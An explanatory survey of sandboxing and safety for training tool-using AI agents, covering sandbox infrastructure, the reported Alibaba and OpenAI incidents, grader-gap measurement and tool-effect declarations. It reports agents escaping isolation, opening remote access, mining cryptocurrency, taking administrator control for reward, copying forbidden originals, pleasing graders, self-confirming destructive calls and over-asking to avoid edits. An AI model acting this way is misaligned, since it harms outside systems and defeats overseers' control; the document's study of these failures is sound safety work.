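The team runs its sandboxes with a system called ROCK. A training program controls each environment through four operations. *Make* creates it, *step* sends an action and returns the result, *reset* restores the starting state, and *close* frees its resources. Each sandbox starts from an *image*, a stored copy of the files and software that a task needs, so eight attempts at one task can begin on identical computers.

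A central scheduler picks a machine for each sandbox, and a small proxy passes messages between the agent and the sandbox. The proxy also enforces rules on outgoing network traffic, and these rules can differ between sandboxes. Every task has its own sandbox, so an agent that crashes or wrecks its files doesn't disturb the others on the same machine. ROCK also limits each sandbox's resources and can save a sandbox's current state as a new image to restart from later.

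Restoring a whole computer is harder than restoring a database. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the sandbox service that Amazon uses for training. Git's commands for discarding changes don't reset everything in a sandbox, such as installed packages and running processes. Before reusing a sandbox for grading, the service compares these with a record made when the sandbox was new, and deletes the sandbox if it can't restore them.

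Network limits can change the reward. Yan and colleagues graded 500 correct fixes to software bugs under different conditions, and 15 passed in some conditions but failed in others. Blocking outgoing traffic accounted for 11 of these. Cutting off the network may therefore penalise correct work, which gives developers a reason to leave it open. *LEGO-RL* (2026) avoids this by storing everything the tests need in the image. It controls the network through a separate component that the agent can't modify.

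Sandboxes also differ in how strongly they separate an agent from the machine underneath. A *container* shares the core of the operating system with everything else on that machine, while a small virtual machine, or *microVM*, has its own. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) report in *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* that one of DeepSeek's servers can hold up to 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs, so choosing the stronger separation can reduce capacity by three quarters. Amazon uses containers, and Yan and colleagues say they don't claim to protect against a malicious program sharing the machine.

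A developer also has to check that the limits are in force. Yan and colleagues tested six sandboxes labeled to deny internet access, and all six could reach the internet. Sandman, the software that created them, had accepted the label without installing the rules that block access. It now creates a sandbox with that label only if it also installs those rules.

### What tens of thousands of sandboxes cost

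ROCK can run tens of thousands of environments at once. Its developers cite earlier studies in which rollouts accounted for about 70% of the cost of reinforcement learning and, in some cases, interaction between agent and environment took more than 15% of training time.

Amazon and DeepSeek have published enough to estimate how much hardware 30,000 simultaneous sandboxes need. Amazon's figures are the amounts it reserves for each sandbox, while DeepSeek's are all the hardware in one unit divided by the highest number of sandboxes that unit has held.

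| | Amazon's Sandman | DeepSeek's DSec |
|---|---|---|
| Most sandboxes at once | 11,858 | About 380,000 |
| Memory per sandbox | 8.6 GB | 0.66 GB |
| Memory for 30,000 | 258 TB | 20 TB |
| Processor cores for 30,000 | 60,000 (virtual) | 2,400 |

The difference comes largely from idle time. In the runs that Yan and colleagues sampled, a sandbox spent 74–91% of its time waiting for the model to write the next action. Amazon reserves a sandbox's full memory and processing power during the wait, while DeepSeek lets many sandboxes share them. Some of DeepSeek's tasks are probably lighter too.

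One type of server in Amazon's cluster has enough memory for 21 of its standard sandboxes, so 30,000 would fill about 1,430 servers. At an assumed price of $5 an hour each, the servers would cost about $170,000 a day, not counting the graphics processors that run and train the model.

### What Alibaba's firewall found

The Alibaba team learned of the problem from security alerts, not from its training curves. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of violations from the team's training servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a wrong setting or an outside attacker, but the violations came back at irregular times in several runs.

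The team then compared the times of the firewall alerts with its training records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent called tools and ran code. The model's logs for those episodes showed that the agent had started the steps that led to the traffic.

In one case, the agent opened an unauthorised connection that could have given someone outside remote access to the machine. The team also found that the agent had used graphics processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. Neither action was requested in a prompt or needed for a task. The team calls both side effects of using tools autonomously under reinforcement learning.

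Mining doesn't help a program pass its tests, so it is not obvious why training would encourage it. If an agent mined and also solved its task, a method that gives every step the same credit would have reinforced both. ROME's training method assigns credit to shorter stretches of a run, which should weaken this effect but not remove it. The team's account doesn't compare how often such actions occurred before and during reinforcement learning, so it is better evidence that the agent's calls led to the traffic than that reinforcement learning caused the behaviour.

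### Agent, package or intruder?

Two other explanations are plausible. The agent may have installed a package for an ordinary reason, and the package may have contained hidden mining code. Or an intruder may have broken into the servers and used them while the agent was working.

Both would explain the remote-access connection, which is of little use to an agent that already controls the machine but very useful to an outside intruder. Mining also needs an account to receive the money. An agent could find or invent one, whereas criminals who write mining software supply their own.

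The match in time between the alerts and the tool calls is weak evidence by itself that the calls caused the alerts. If 10,000 agents each call a tool every 30 seconds, about 333 calls begin every second, so any alert will coincide with some agent's call, whatever caused it. The evidence is much stronger if each alert came from the same sandbox as the suspicious call. The team refers to specific episodes, which suggests that it could trace the traffic this closely, but it doesn't give the details.

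More specific evidence could distinguish the three explanations:

| Evidence | The agent chose to do it | Hidden code in a package | An intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's commands | Mention mining or the outside address | Only install or run something ordinary | Have no link to the traffic |
| Installing the same packages without the agent | No suspicious traffic | Suspicious traffic | No suspicious traffic |
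| Servers with no agent running | Quiet | Quiet, if nothing is left behind | Traffic may continue |
| Owner of the mining account | Nobody, or someone the agent read about | A known criminal group, perhaps | A known criminal group, perhaps |

The agent's exact commands would probably answer most of the question. The logs the team describes already make it less likely that an intruder acted alone, because they show the agent starting the relevant steps. They don't rule out a malicious package, because the agent could have started the steps that led to the mining by installing one. Neither the team nor Alibaba immediately responded to questions from Axios for its March 2026 article on the paper, *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*.

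The answer matters for training, because an agent that chose to mine cryptocurrency would need a different correction from one that trusted a bad package. It matters less for the sandbox, because in all three cases traffic that no task needed left the training servers and a firewall outside the training system flagged it.

### Safety data and stricter limits

The team searched all its logs for similar behaviour and sorted what it found into three groups: harmful actions, failures to respect limits that people had set, and behaviour that people can't trust or check, such as hiding an aim or altering a log. The second group includes irreversible operations that nobody had explicitly authorised.

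The team then built training tasks with a temptation or trap inside ordinary work. In one example, the agent has to edit code, and the task steers it towards changing protected system files as a shortcut. The team placed traps in the prompt, in the repository's files and packages, and in the descriptions or side effects of tools. For each task, it also produced an example trajectory that avoided the trap, for use in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

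Traps in packages would also help if the mining had come from hidden code. But Yu's experiments suggested that imitating clean runs may not be enough to stop forbidden calls. Axios reports that the Alibaba team also placed tighter restrictions on the model.

### OpenAI's training runs

In May and June 2026, OpenAI began reinforcement learning on several research models it didn't plan to release. During those runs and in security tests in July, the models' actions went beyond the intended isolation and eventually reached other companies' systems, including Hugging Face's, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI described these events in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

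OpenAI later reviewed millions of rollouts, including the models' written reasoning. In a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible, agents tried to probe the environment outside the task more often as training went on. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, they did this especially often when the tools they expected were missing or broken.

Some of this probing earned a positive reward. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it into its answer and received a high score. Another had to publish a post with a particular update time, but its tools couldn't set it. The agent took administrator control of the machine, changed the time and also received a positive reward.

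To see why this is hard to avoid, suppose the delete function in the calendar assistant's sandbox is broken. Seven of eight attempts report the fault and leave the calendar as it was. The eighth gets into the calendar's database by a route it isn't supposed to use and removes entry 204. A verifier that checks only the final calendar gives the eighth attempt 1 and the others 0. With group-relative advantages, the eighth attempt gets

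$$\frac{1-0.125}{0.331}\approx 2.65,$$

and each honest report gets −0.38. (OpenAI hasn't said that it uses this formula, but other methods that reward only success push in the same direction.)

If all eight attempts had reported the fault, the policy would have learned nothing. With this verifier, a broken task therefore changes the policy only when an agent gets around the fault. The effect is also self-reinforcing. If the policy tries the forbidden route in 1% of attempts, about 8% of groups of eight contain at least one example, and if it does so in 10% of attempts, about 57% do.

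OpenAI tries to repair broken tasks, but says faults are hard to eliminate at the scale of its training runs. It also says it can be difficult to distinguish a clever shortcut from a forbidden one, because developers often want an agent to find efficient solutions they hadn't thought of.

OpenAI is fairly cautious about how much this training contributed to the events in July. Rewarding probing can make it more common, and the rising rate fits that explanation, but there was no matching run without such rewards for comparison. The length and difficulty of the July tests also mattered. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another without permission.

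In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant while the more serious cases rose sharply, so counting violations alone would have missed the change.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal OpenAI team noticed forbidden internet access about a month before a security tool raised an alert on 27 June. The staff on duty decided they didn't need to stop the work. As at Alibaba, a rising reward gave no warning, because successful cheating also raises the reward.

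### Rewarding an agent for stopping

OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that score how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did. These graders reward an agent for recognising that a task is broken, asking for clarification, or stopping safely when it can't continue. In the broken calendar example, such a grader might give each of the seven honest reports 1 and the forbidden route 0. The advantages would be 0.38 for each report and −2.65 for the forbidden route, reversing the earlier signs.

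A reward for stopping can also teach an agent to give up too easily, much as Composer learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits. One way to limit this is to reward stopping only when the task really is broken. Suppose that is true of a share $b$ of tasks, and the agent has a chance $p$ of solving a task that isn't broken. If the agent can't tell which kind it has, stopping earns $b$ on average and continuing earns $(1-b)p$, so stopping pays better whenever

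$$p<\frac{b}{1-b}.$$

If 22% of tasks are broken, the agent does better to abandon every task on which its chance of success is below 28%, including many it could sometimes solve. The developer therefore has to keep broken tasks fairly rare or give the agent good ways to recognise them.

OpenAI is also extending reward models that penalise unsafe behaviour to more of its training runs, and building environments where agents have to stay within their permissions even after finding a password or receiving instructions from another agent. It is setting thresholds that determine whether it contains a problem immediately, corrects it during the run or fixes it before the next one.

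OpenAI now uses automated monitors to watch all reinforcement learning with tools for its more capable models. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covers. The company believes the current system would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems.

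OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned run for longer. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety. The company was responding both to the incident and to its finding that an upcoming model, Astra, might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks by itself. It restarted the large run on 28 August, after adding new safety and security requirements, while some smaller experiments remained on hold.

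A later test gives some evidence of improvement. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes simulated versions of the hardest security tasks, with tempting targets outside the assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the July incident, went after those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra went after them in none. The two models differ in many ways, so the comparison can't show which changes to training helped.

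### Does training teach a model to please its grader?

A model could also avoid forbidden targets because it expects a grader to penalise it for touching them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to measure how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader wants.

They begin with two copies of the same model and fine-tune each on invented articles, papers and textbooks. For one copy, the documents imply that graders reward a compact way of writing loops in Python, called a list comprehension, while another authority prefers ordinary loops. That authority may be the user, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European regulation. The other copy reads the opposite. Both copies then write code, and the researchers calculate

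$$\text{grader gap}=\text{rate}_f(G_f,D_{\neg f})-\text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f},D_f).$$

$f$ is the list comprehension, and $\text{rate}_f$ is how often a copy uses it instead of an ordinary loop. $G_f$ means the grader prefers $f$, and $D_{\neg f}$ means the other authority prefers the opposite. If the first copy uses list comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both preferences would have a gap near zero, and one that followed the other authority would have a negative gap.

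It matters that the documents set the two preferences against each other. If they mentioned only the grader's, a model might write list comprehensions because it assumed users wanted them too, or because it had just read so much about them.

Højmark and colleagues applied this test to several versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run without safety training. The later versions sided with the grader more. When the test instead involved a conflict between two other authorities, the gap was small and changed little across versions. This makes it less likely that later versions had simply become better at following any preference they read about.

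The pattern also appeared in tests of honesty. In one test, the model promises a supervisor that it won't use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without that tool. The test compares two copies of the model, one that has learned that graders reward finishing at any cost and one that has learned that they reward honesty. The two copies of an early version behaved similarly. In the late version, whether a copy kept its promise depended much more on what it had learned about graders.

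The researchers also checked the measure on models whose behavior they already knew. Training one open model to exploit flaws in its rewards raised its grader gap from 33 to 86 points. The gap changed much less in a second model, but that model had also picked up the cheating less strongly.

The o3 results come from a single training run and don't involve agents probing a sandbox, so they can't show what caused the behaviour in OpenAI's later models. They do suggest a limit to rewards for safe stopping. Those rewards could teach an agent to respect its permissions, or to respect them only when it thinks a grader is checking. The agent would pass the same test either way, so Astra's clean result can't rule out the second possibility, in which the agent might behave differently with no grader present.

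### Which environments each stage may use

Verma proposes that an agent acting on websites should get access to more realistic systems only after it has earned confidence at the previous stage.

| Stage | Permitted environment | Irreversible actions |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Recorded trajectories | None |
| Direct preference optimisation | Records and results of safety checks | None |
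| Reinforcement learning | Sandbox or mock services | None |
| Final tests before release | Dry run | None |
| Normal use | Live system | Within limits, with a person confirming risky ones |

In a dry run, the software works out what a call would do without carrying it out. Verma justifies the rule by noting that agents explore during reinforcement learning, so one may press a real delete button thousands of times overnight. Composer's live training openly breaks the rule, since the policy is still learning while it acts on users' computers.

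Alibaba and OpenAI both used sandboxes, so they at least nominally followed the rule for reinforcement learning. The table treats sandboxes and mock services as equally safe, with "None" in the last column for both. That is true of a mock calendar because it has no real guests to email. But a sandbox runs real code on a machine physically connected to others, so "None" is true only if every limit works.

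The rule also starts too late, because it doesn't cover data collection. Recorded trajectories are safe to train on, but someone had to run an agent to record them. The Alibaba team says it encountered the unsafe behaviour while generating trajectories, and AgentBrew's log also came from calls to real applications. Adding a first row for data collection, with the same limits as reinforcement learning, would fix this.

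Dry runs would have prevented the harm in OpenAI's July tests, but they would also have defeated the tests' purpose, which was to measure whether a model could make an attack work. A model can show that only by running the code. Ordinary coding agents have a milder version of this problem, since testing a program requires running it. Verma's rule suits web agents better, because a developer can replace the few buttons that have lasting effects.

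For agents that run code, the rule requires testing the sandbox itself before each stage. The developer should try to reach forbidden systems from inside, as Yan and colleagues did with their six sandboxes, and repeat the test after every change. Small gaps matter when there are many sandboxes. Amazon created 3.1 million in two weeks, so a fault affecting one in a million would be expected about three times.

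Even that calculation may be too optimistic, because it assumes that failures are random, and a policy rewarded for probing will look for the gaps. OpenAI now requires risky code to run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls, and is developing tools that use its own models to regularly attack its research environments.

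## EffectWorld: teaching agents which calls cannot be undone

A sandbox limits what a bad call can reach, but a useful agent eventually has to work on a real calendar or bank account. There it needs to recognise calls it can't undo and ask before making them. Researchers studied a version of this problem before language models used tools, mostly with simulated agents moving around small grids.

### Penalising lost options

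Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, reduce an agent's reward when its action closes off possible futures. At each step the agent receives

$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\, d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $r$ is the task reward, $s_{t+1}$ is the state after the action, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. The *baseline* $s'_{t+1}$ is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing at that step. The penalty $d$ is called *relative reachability*:

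$$d(s;s')=\frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal S}\max\big(R(s';x)-R(s;x),\,0\big).$$

$\mathcal S$ is the set of all states. In the simplest version, $R(s;x)$ is 1 if the agent can get from state $s$ to state $x$ and 0 if it can't. The penalty is then the share of all states that the agent could have reached from the baseline but can no longer reach.

Suppose the calendar has three possible states. In "duplicate", entries 118 and 204 both exist. In "tidy", only the real meeting, 118, exists, and in "lost", only the empty copy, 204, exists. The assistant can recreate an empty copy but not the meeting's notes and guest list. It can therefore reach all three states from "duplicate" or "tidy", but it can't leave "lost". The baseline is "duplicate", where the assistant starts.

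| Call | New state | States lost | Penalty | Reward minus penalty ($\beta=1$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete 204 | Tidy | None | 0 | 1 |
| Delete 240 (error) | Duplicate | None | 0 | 0 |
| Delete 118 | Lost | Duplicate, tidy | 2/3 | −0.67 |

Unlike a reward for success alone, this scores losing the meeting below the harmless error.

The choice of baseline matters. If the penalty compared each state with the starting state, the assistant would lose reward whenever a colleague cancelled a meeting for good, so it would have a reason to stop the colleague. Comparing with a world in which the agent never acted causes a different problem. In one of the grids, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt, then puts it back and lets it break, because the vase would have broken without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues found that relative reachability with the step-by-step baseline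 avoided both problems. Unlike a simple test of whether the agent can return to the baseline, relative reachability also penalises breaking a hundred vases more than breaking one.

### Limiting expected harm

Developers can also keep harm out of the reward and set a limit on it:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E_\pi[R]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E_\pi[C]\le d.$$

$R$ is the total reward of a run, $C$ is the total harm it does, and $d$ is the most harm the developer will accept on average. Developers commonly train a policy under this limit by maximising $R-\lambda C$ and raising $\lambda$, the weight on harm, while the average harm exceeds $d$.

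This works if the developer can say exactly what counts as harm. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a general rule against irreversible changes is too rigid, since an agent that must always be able to return to its starting state can't break eggs for an omelette, even if the user wants one. The same rule would stop the calendar assistant from ever sending an email.

Neither approach extends directly to an agent with thousands of tools. Computing relative reachability exactly requires knowing which states the agent can reach from every other state. A calendar of 300 events, each either present or deleted, has $2^{300}$ states, or about $2\times10^{90}$. Krakovna and colleagues say the exact measure is impractical beyond small grids. Their experiments also relied on a perfect model of what would happen if the agent did nothing. An agent that uses another company's service sees only what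 the tools return and has no such model.

Limiting expected harm doesn't require mapping the states, but someone has to measure the harm, usually after it has happened. Confirming even a limit of one destructive mistake in 1,000 runs takes about 3,000 runs without one.

### Declaring what each tool does

A simpler approach is to declare what each tool can do before it is used. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) introduces EffectWorld, a simulated office in which every tool has such a declaration. The idea comes from compilers, which track what each piece of a program may read or change so that they can reorder the pieces safely.

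The office has 18 tools for contacts, a calendar, email and a task list. Each tool has one of four effects, and each effect implies a rule.

| Effect | What the call does | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | Computes a result from its arguments | Turn "next Friday" into a date | Don't call it if the answer is already known |
| Read | Looks at stored information | Find events | Don't repeat it unless something has changed |
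| Write | Makes a change that the user can correct later | Move an event | Read the current state first |
| Destructive | Deletes data, reaches other people or moves money | Delete an event, send an email | Propose it and wait for the user to confirm |

Sending an email only adds a message to the mailbox, but it counts as destructive because the recipients may read it.

The declaration also records whether a tool is *idempotent*, meaning that calling it twice with the same arguments leaves the same state as calling it once. This is separate from whether the user can undo the call. Creating an event is a correctable write, but doing it twice leaves a duplicate, whereas cancelling an order twice has the same effect as cancelling it once. Kovalenko and Redchych cite an experiment in which advanced agents repeated a write in 56–74% of cases where the first attempt was still in progress or the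 request had arrived twice.

Finally, each tool has a *footprint*, a list of what it reads and writes. For example, `find_events` reads all events, and `update_event` reads and writes the event whose number appears in the call.

### Checking a run by replaying it

EffectWorld's verifier takes the recorded calls from a run and repeats them on a fresh copy of the office. It looks up each tool's declaration and checks that

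- every destructive call follows a proposal that the user confirmed
- the agent never repeats a write that isn't idempotent
- the agent read the relevant information before each write.

If the assistant finds entries 118 and 204 and deletes 204 without asking, the final calendar is correct but the run fails, because the delete tool is destructive and the user did not confirm the deletion. If the assistant first asks "Shall I delete the empty copy, 204?" and the user agrees, the run passes. No person or language model has to read the conversation and judge whether the call was dangerous. Once a developer has declared the delete tool, the same check works for every run that uses it.

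The verifier also checks that the run achieved the goal, gave the user the necessary facts and changed nothing else. A program generates each task together with a correct solution, so these checks don't need human labels either. They matter because the simulated user agrees to any proposal it recognises, including one to delete the wrong entry. If the assistant proposed deleting 118, the call would count as confirmed, and only the check on the final calendar would catch the mistake.

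These rules could also help with a problem Cursor had with Composer, which learned to ask questions to avoid risky edits. The declarations specify when a question is necessary, so a developer could reward questions before destructive calls and not elsewhere. Kovalenko and Redchych suggest using the verifier as a reward for reinforcement learning but haven't tried it. The three safety rules alone wouldn't be enough, since an agent that asks before every call never breaks the first rule.

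### Training Qwen3-4B

Kovalenko and Redchych fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on correct runs of 2,988 office tasks, each recorded in two formats, and about 15,000 tool-use conversations from public datasets. They trained only a small set of added weights, which took about ten hours on one graphics processor. They instructed the model in its prompt to confirm irreversible actions, but didn't include the declarations in the tool descriptions.

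They tested it on 498 new tasks of the nine familiar kinds and on 775 harder ones, which added eight unfamiliar kinds and six irrelevant tools. Another 547 tasks took place in an online shop whose 17 tools never appeared in training. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed. The last column counts payments, cancellations and refunds that the user hadn't confirmed.

| Training | Familiar tasks | Harder tasks | Unseen shop | Unconfirmed calls in the shop |
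|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 51.7 | 74.4 | 7 |
| Good examples | 99.2 | 81.5 | 82.6 | 24 |
| The same, then more good examples | 99.4 | 81.3 | 83.7 | 24 |
| The same, then unlikelihood | 99.0 | 77.8 | 62.9 | 16 |
| The same, then negative preference optimisation | 99.0 | 77.4 | 71.3 | 16 |
| The same, then DPO | 99.4 | 78.7 | 67.1 | 5 |

On the familiar tasks, the untrained model made 94 irreversible calls without asking for confirmation. Some were deletions, but most sent emails. The model asked before about two thirds of deletions but rarely before sending anything. It also changed something unrelated in 10% of tasks. After training, the rates of unconfirmed irreversible calls and unrelated changes were both close to zero.

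The harder tasks show that a model can learn to confirm an action without learning to check whether it has chosen the right target. When two contacts shared a first name, no version of Qwen3-4B, trained or untrained, asked which one the user meant. One trained version deleted the wrong event in 12 of 29 tasks where two events had the same title and could be distinguished only by date. Training also made the model more likely to reply to people who had never written. The untrained model handled 75% of those tasks correctly, compared with 19% after training on good examples.

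### Do bad examples help?

The last four rows of the table compare ways of continuing the training for 300 steps. One uses only more good examples. The others also use 7,580 pairs, each with a good and a bad next action from the same point in a conversation. Kovalenko and Redchych made some of the bad actions by altering correct ones, for example by having the agent delete an event when it should have asked a question. They took others from wasteful runs, after replaying each run without a particular call to show that the call was unnecessary.

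Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of the bad action directly. If the model gives a token of that action probability $p$, the loss is

$$-\log(1-p),$$

which is 2.3 at $p=0.9$ and 0.1 at $p=0.1$. Negative preference optimisation does much the same but pushes less and less as the bad action becomes rarer than it was under the reference model. DPO compares the good and bad actions. All three methods kept some training on good examples.

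Agents trained on both good and bad examples completed no more of the harder tasks or the shop tasks than agents trained on good examples alone. The bad examples seem to have discouraged useful actions that resembled the bad ones. For example, some training pairs penalised the agent for making several separate calls when one would do. After unlikelihood training, success at adding several items to the shopping cart fell from 96% to 30%.

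Kovalenko and Redchych's conclusion that the bad examples added nothing is fair for task success but may be too strong for safety, since DPO cut the unconfirmed calls in the shop from 24 to 5. DPO had a similar benefit and drawback in Yu's experiments, although the bad examples were different, with Yu's coming from the model's own runs. At most 1,200 of Kovalenko and Redchych's 7,580 pairs, or 16%, concerned the three safety rules, and nobody trained a version on those pairs alone. The DPO result also comes from a single training run, and two runs of negative preference optimisation produced 16 and 53 unconfirmed calls.

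An earlier attempt failed because its loss penalised the whole bad turn, including the closing marker that every tool call needs. The models learned to leave that marker out, but the loss on the bad examples fell to zero, so it did not reveal the problem.

Good training examples can also do harm if they show the wrong situation. In the first version of the training data, some public conversations contained stock refusals such as "I don't have access to a tool that can do that". The resulting model still completed 99.4% of the familiar office tasks, but on one part of BFCL, the function-calling test, its accuracy fell from 88.0% to 31.4%. Its replies often stated that it lacked a tool it had just received. Removing the refusals from the training data raised the accuracy to 84.8%.

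### Confirmation on unfamiliar tools

In the unseen shop, the agent completed more tasks after training and wrote about a third as much text, but it made 24 unconfirmed payments, cancellations and refunds, up from 7. Depending on the version, the fine-tuned agents paid without asking in 13 to 19 of the 28 tasks that involved buying something. When the simulated user complained about the wording of the answer, one agent placed the order two more times.

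The same thing happened with three smaller models, some from other developers. Their unconfirmed calls in the shop rose from 1 to 45, from 2 to 6 and from 2 to 39. The starting figures were low partly because the untrained models completed only 8–14% of the shop tasks, and one rarely called a tool at all. Qwen3-4B is better evidence because it could already shop successfully before training and usually asked before paying.

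The model probably learned to confirm before `delete_event` and `send_email` rather than before destructive calls in general. Its tool descriptions didn't include the declarations, so it had little besides the tools' names to tell it which calls were destructive. Kovalenko and Redchych tested this by adding the declarations to the descriptions and renaming the office tools in a third of the office examples. Unconfirmed calls fell only from 24 to 19, which could be chance, although success at buying an item rose from 32% to 50%. They suspect the model needs to see destructive tools under many more names.

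Training for one kind of caution can weaken another. The model was trained on 1,500 additional examples in which the available tools looked relevant but weren't, to teach it to decline requests that none of its tools could serve. It became much better at declining, but in the shop its unconfirmed calls rose to 64 and its success at buying an item fell to 7%. It seems to have learned to choose more sharply between calling and declining, and to ask less often.

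### Does safety training last?

Developers who train an agent to be careful usually go on to train it to be useful. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, tested whether the agent stays careful. The experiments used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which one language model simulates the tools and another scores the agent's safety and helpfulness separately from 0 to 3. In one task, the user asks for a larger dose of a patient's medicine but doesn't say how much. Before safety training, the model guessed 1,500 mg and changed the record, but afterward it asked for the dose.

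Plaut ran 27 models on all the tasks, which gave 3,888 runs, and paired runs whose scores differed by at least 2 points. Plaut then used DPO to train four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on these pairs, some for safety, some for helpfulness, and some for one and then the other. Each experiment used half the tasks for training pairs and the other half for testing. To keep a model from learning one scorer's quirks, Plaut trained it on one scorer's ratings and tested it with another's.

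If $S$ is safety training and $H$ is helpfulness training, the share of the safety gain that survives is

$$\text{persistence}=\frac{\text{safety}(S\text{ then }H)-\text{safety}(H)}{\text{safety}(S)-\text{safety}(H)}.$$

For example, if helpfulness training alone gives a safety score of 1.5, safety training alone gives 2.5, and safety training followed by helpfulness training gives 2.34, the persistence is 0.84. Persistence in Plaut's experiments averaged 0.84 at both training strengths tested, with individual results ranging from 0.64 to 1.05. When the order was reversed, only 11% of the helpfulness gain survived safety training at one strength and 4% at the other.

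Plaut had expected helpfulness training to undo most of the safety gain, as it often does in chatbots trained to refuse harmful requests. The result is encouraging but doesn't show that an agent can be both safe and helpful. Across all the training runs, safer models were less helpful, and training for both together produced another compromise. Some of the models that supplied the examples did better. One scorer rated GPT-5.1, for instance, at 2.60 for helpfulness and 2.51 for safety.

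Plaut also couldn't rule out that the helpfulness training was weak, in which case persistence would be high because the second stage changed little. The test tasks came from the same benchmark as the training tasks, so the experiment provides less evidence about unfamiliar tools than EffectWorld's shop does.

The tools' results were also invented. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) compares 40 tests and finds that the realism of the environment affects how safe an agent appears. It notes that only 68.8% of the failures in the original ToolEmu study held up as real-world risks.

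### Labels on real tools

EffectWorld's declarations are reliable because the people who wrote them also wrote the tools. For real tools, the nearest equivalent is a set of labels in MCP, the standard through which the tools in Toucan and AgentBrew reach the model. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project that maintains the standard, describes four optional yes-or-no hints: whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether it is safe to repeat, and whether it deals with the outside world. If a server leaves them out, each hint defaults to the riskier answer.

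A developer could build part of EffectWorld's verifier from these hints. The repetition hint would help detect harmful repeats, and the destructive hint would help show when to require confirmation. But the hints don't identify which records a call touches, so the verifier couldn't check that the agent had read the right record first.

MCP and EffectWorld also use "destructive" differently. In MCP, it is the opposite of "additive", and the project advises developers to mark additive tools as non-destructive. Sending an email adds a message and removes nothing, so a careful developer could mark an email tool as non-destructive, although EffectWorld requires confirmation for it. Combining the destructive hint with the one about the outside world would identify many such tools.

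*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) examined 98,291 tools in the official MCP registry and found that the hints are common but too coarse to rule out many failures. Suppose an agent with a budget of €1,500 books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both calls succeed, but together they exceed the budget. The agent cancels the hotel, and the user is left with a nonrefundable flight. Labels on individual tools don't show that the two bookings conflict, or whether a payment that timed out went through.

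In practice, few systems act on the labels. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines the code of 1,000 MCP projects and estimates that 90% of destructive tools have no confirmation step of their own. About 70% have no destructive label either, though the margin of error is wide (43–88%). The paper also examines 41 open-source applications and development kits that connect models to tools. By default, 32 have no approval step, and in 39 the destructive label has no effect.

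Some tools ask for confirmation but let the model supply it by setting an argument such as `confirm=true`. In a simple test with five programs, the model set the argument itself each time. In a log, such a call looks like one that a person confirmed.

### Degrees of reversibility

Each hint is either true or false, but calls vary in how hard they are to undo, from a single click to legal action. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five classes and applies them to 536 tools from 20 MCP servers. The calendar examples here are illustrations.

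| Class | Meaning | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | Search the calendar | Act |
| R1 | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | Edit a private note after saving a copy | Act, then tell the user |
| R2 | A further action makes up for it at a known cost | Book a room with a cancellation fee | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| R3 | Recovery needs another person or unlimited effort | Remove someone's access | Ask every time |
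| R4 | Nobody can undo it | Email the guests | Never act without permission |

A call's class can depend on its arguments. A database tool that accepts any command might be R0 for a simple query and R4 for a deletion. The class can also depend on the setup, since editing a file counts as R1 only if the system saves a copy before the edit. EffectWorld's four effects don't make these distinctions.

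Waghmare and Sufi compared their classes with those that MCP's hints imply. The two differed for 118 of the 481 tools with usable hints. If an application required approval from R2 upwards and relied on the hints, it would skip approval for 20 tools that need it under Waghmare and Sufi's classes, and ask for approval for 41 that don't.

The classes may still be wrong. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving suggestions from an AI system, only 75 of the new ratings matched the originals, and 67 were more cautious. One source of disagreement is a rule that incidental notifications don't count when judging whether a change is reversible. Under that rule, deleting entry 118 could count as R1 if the calendar keeps deleted entries, even though the deletion also emails a cancellation to twelve guests.

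Waghmare and Sufi also tested some of the promised ways to undo a call. Saving a file and restoring it later recovered the original but erased any changes someone else had made in the meantime. In Git, the usual way to undo a commit failed to restore an unfinished merge. Reopening a closed browser tab sometimes restored the user's draft, depending on the browser and the type of text box.

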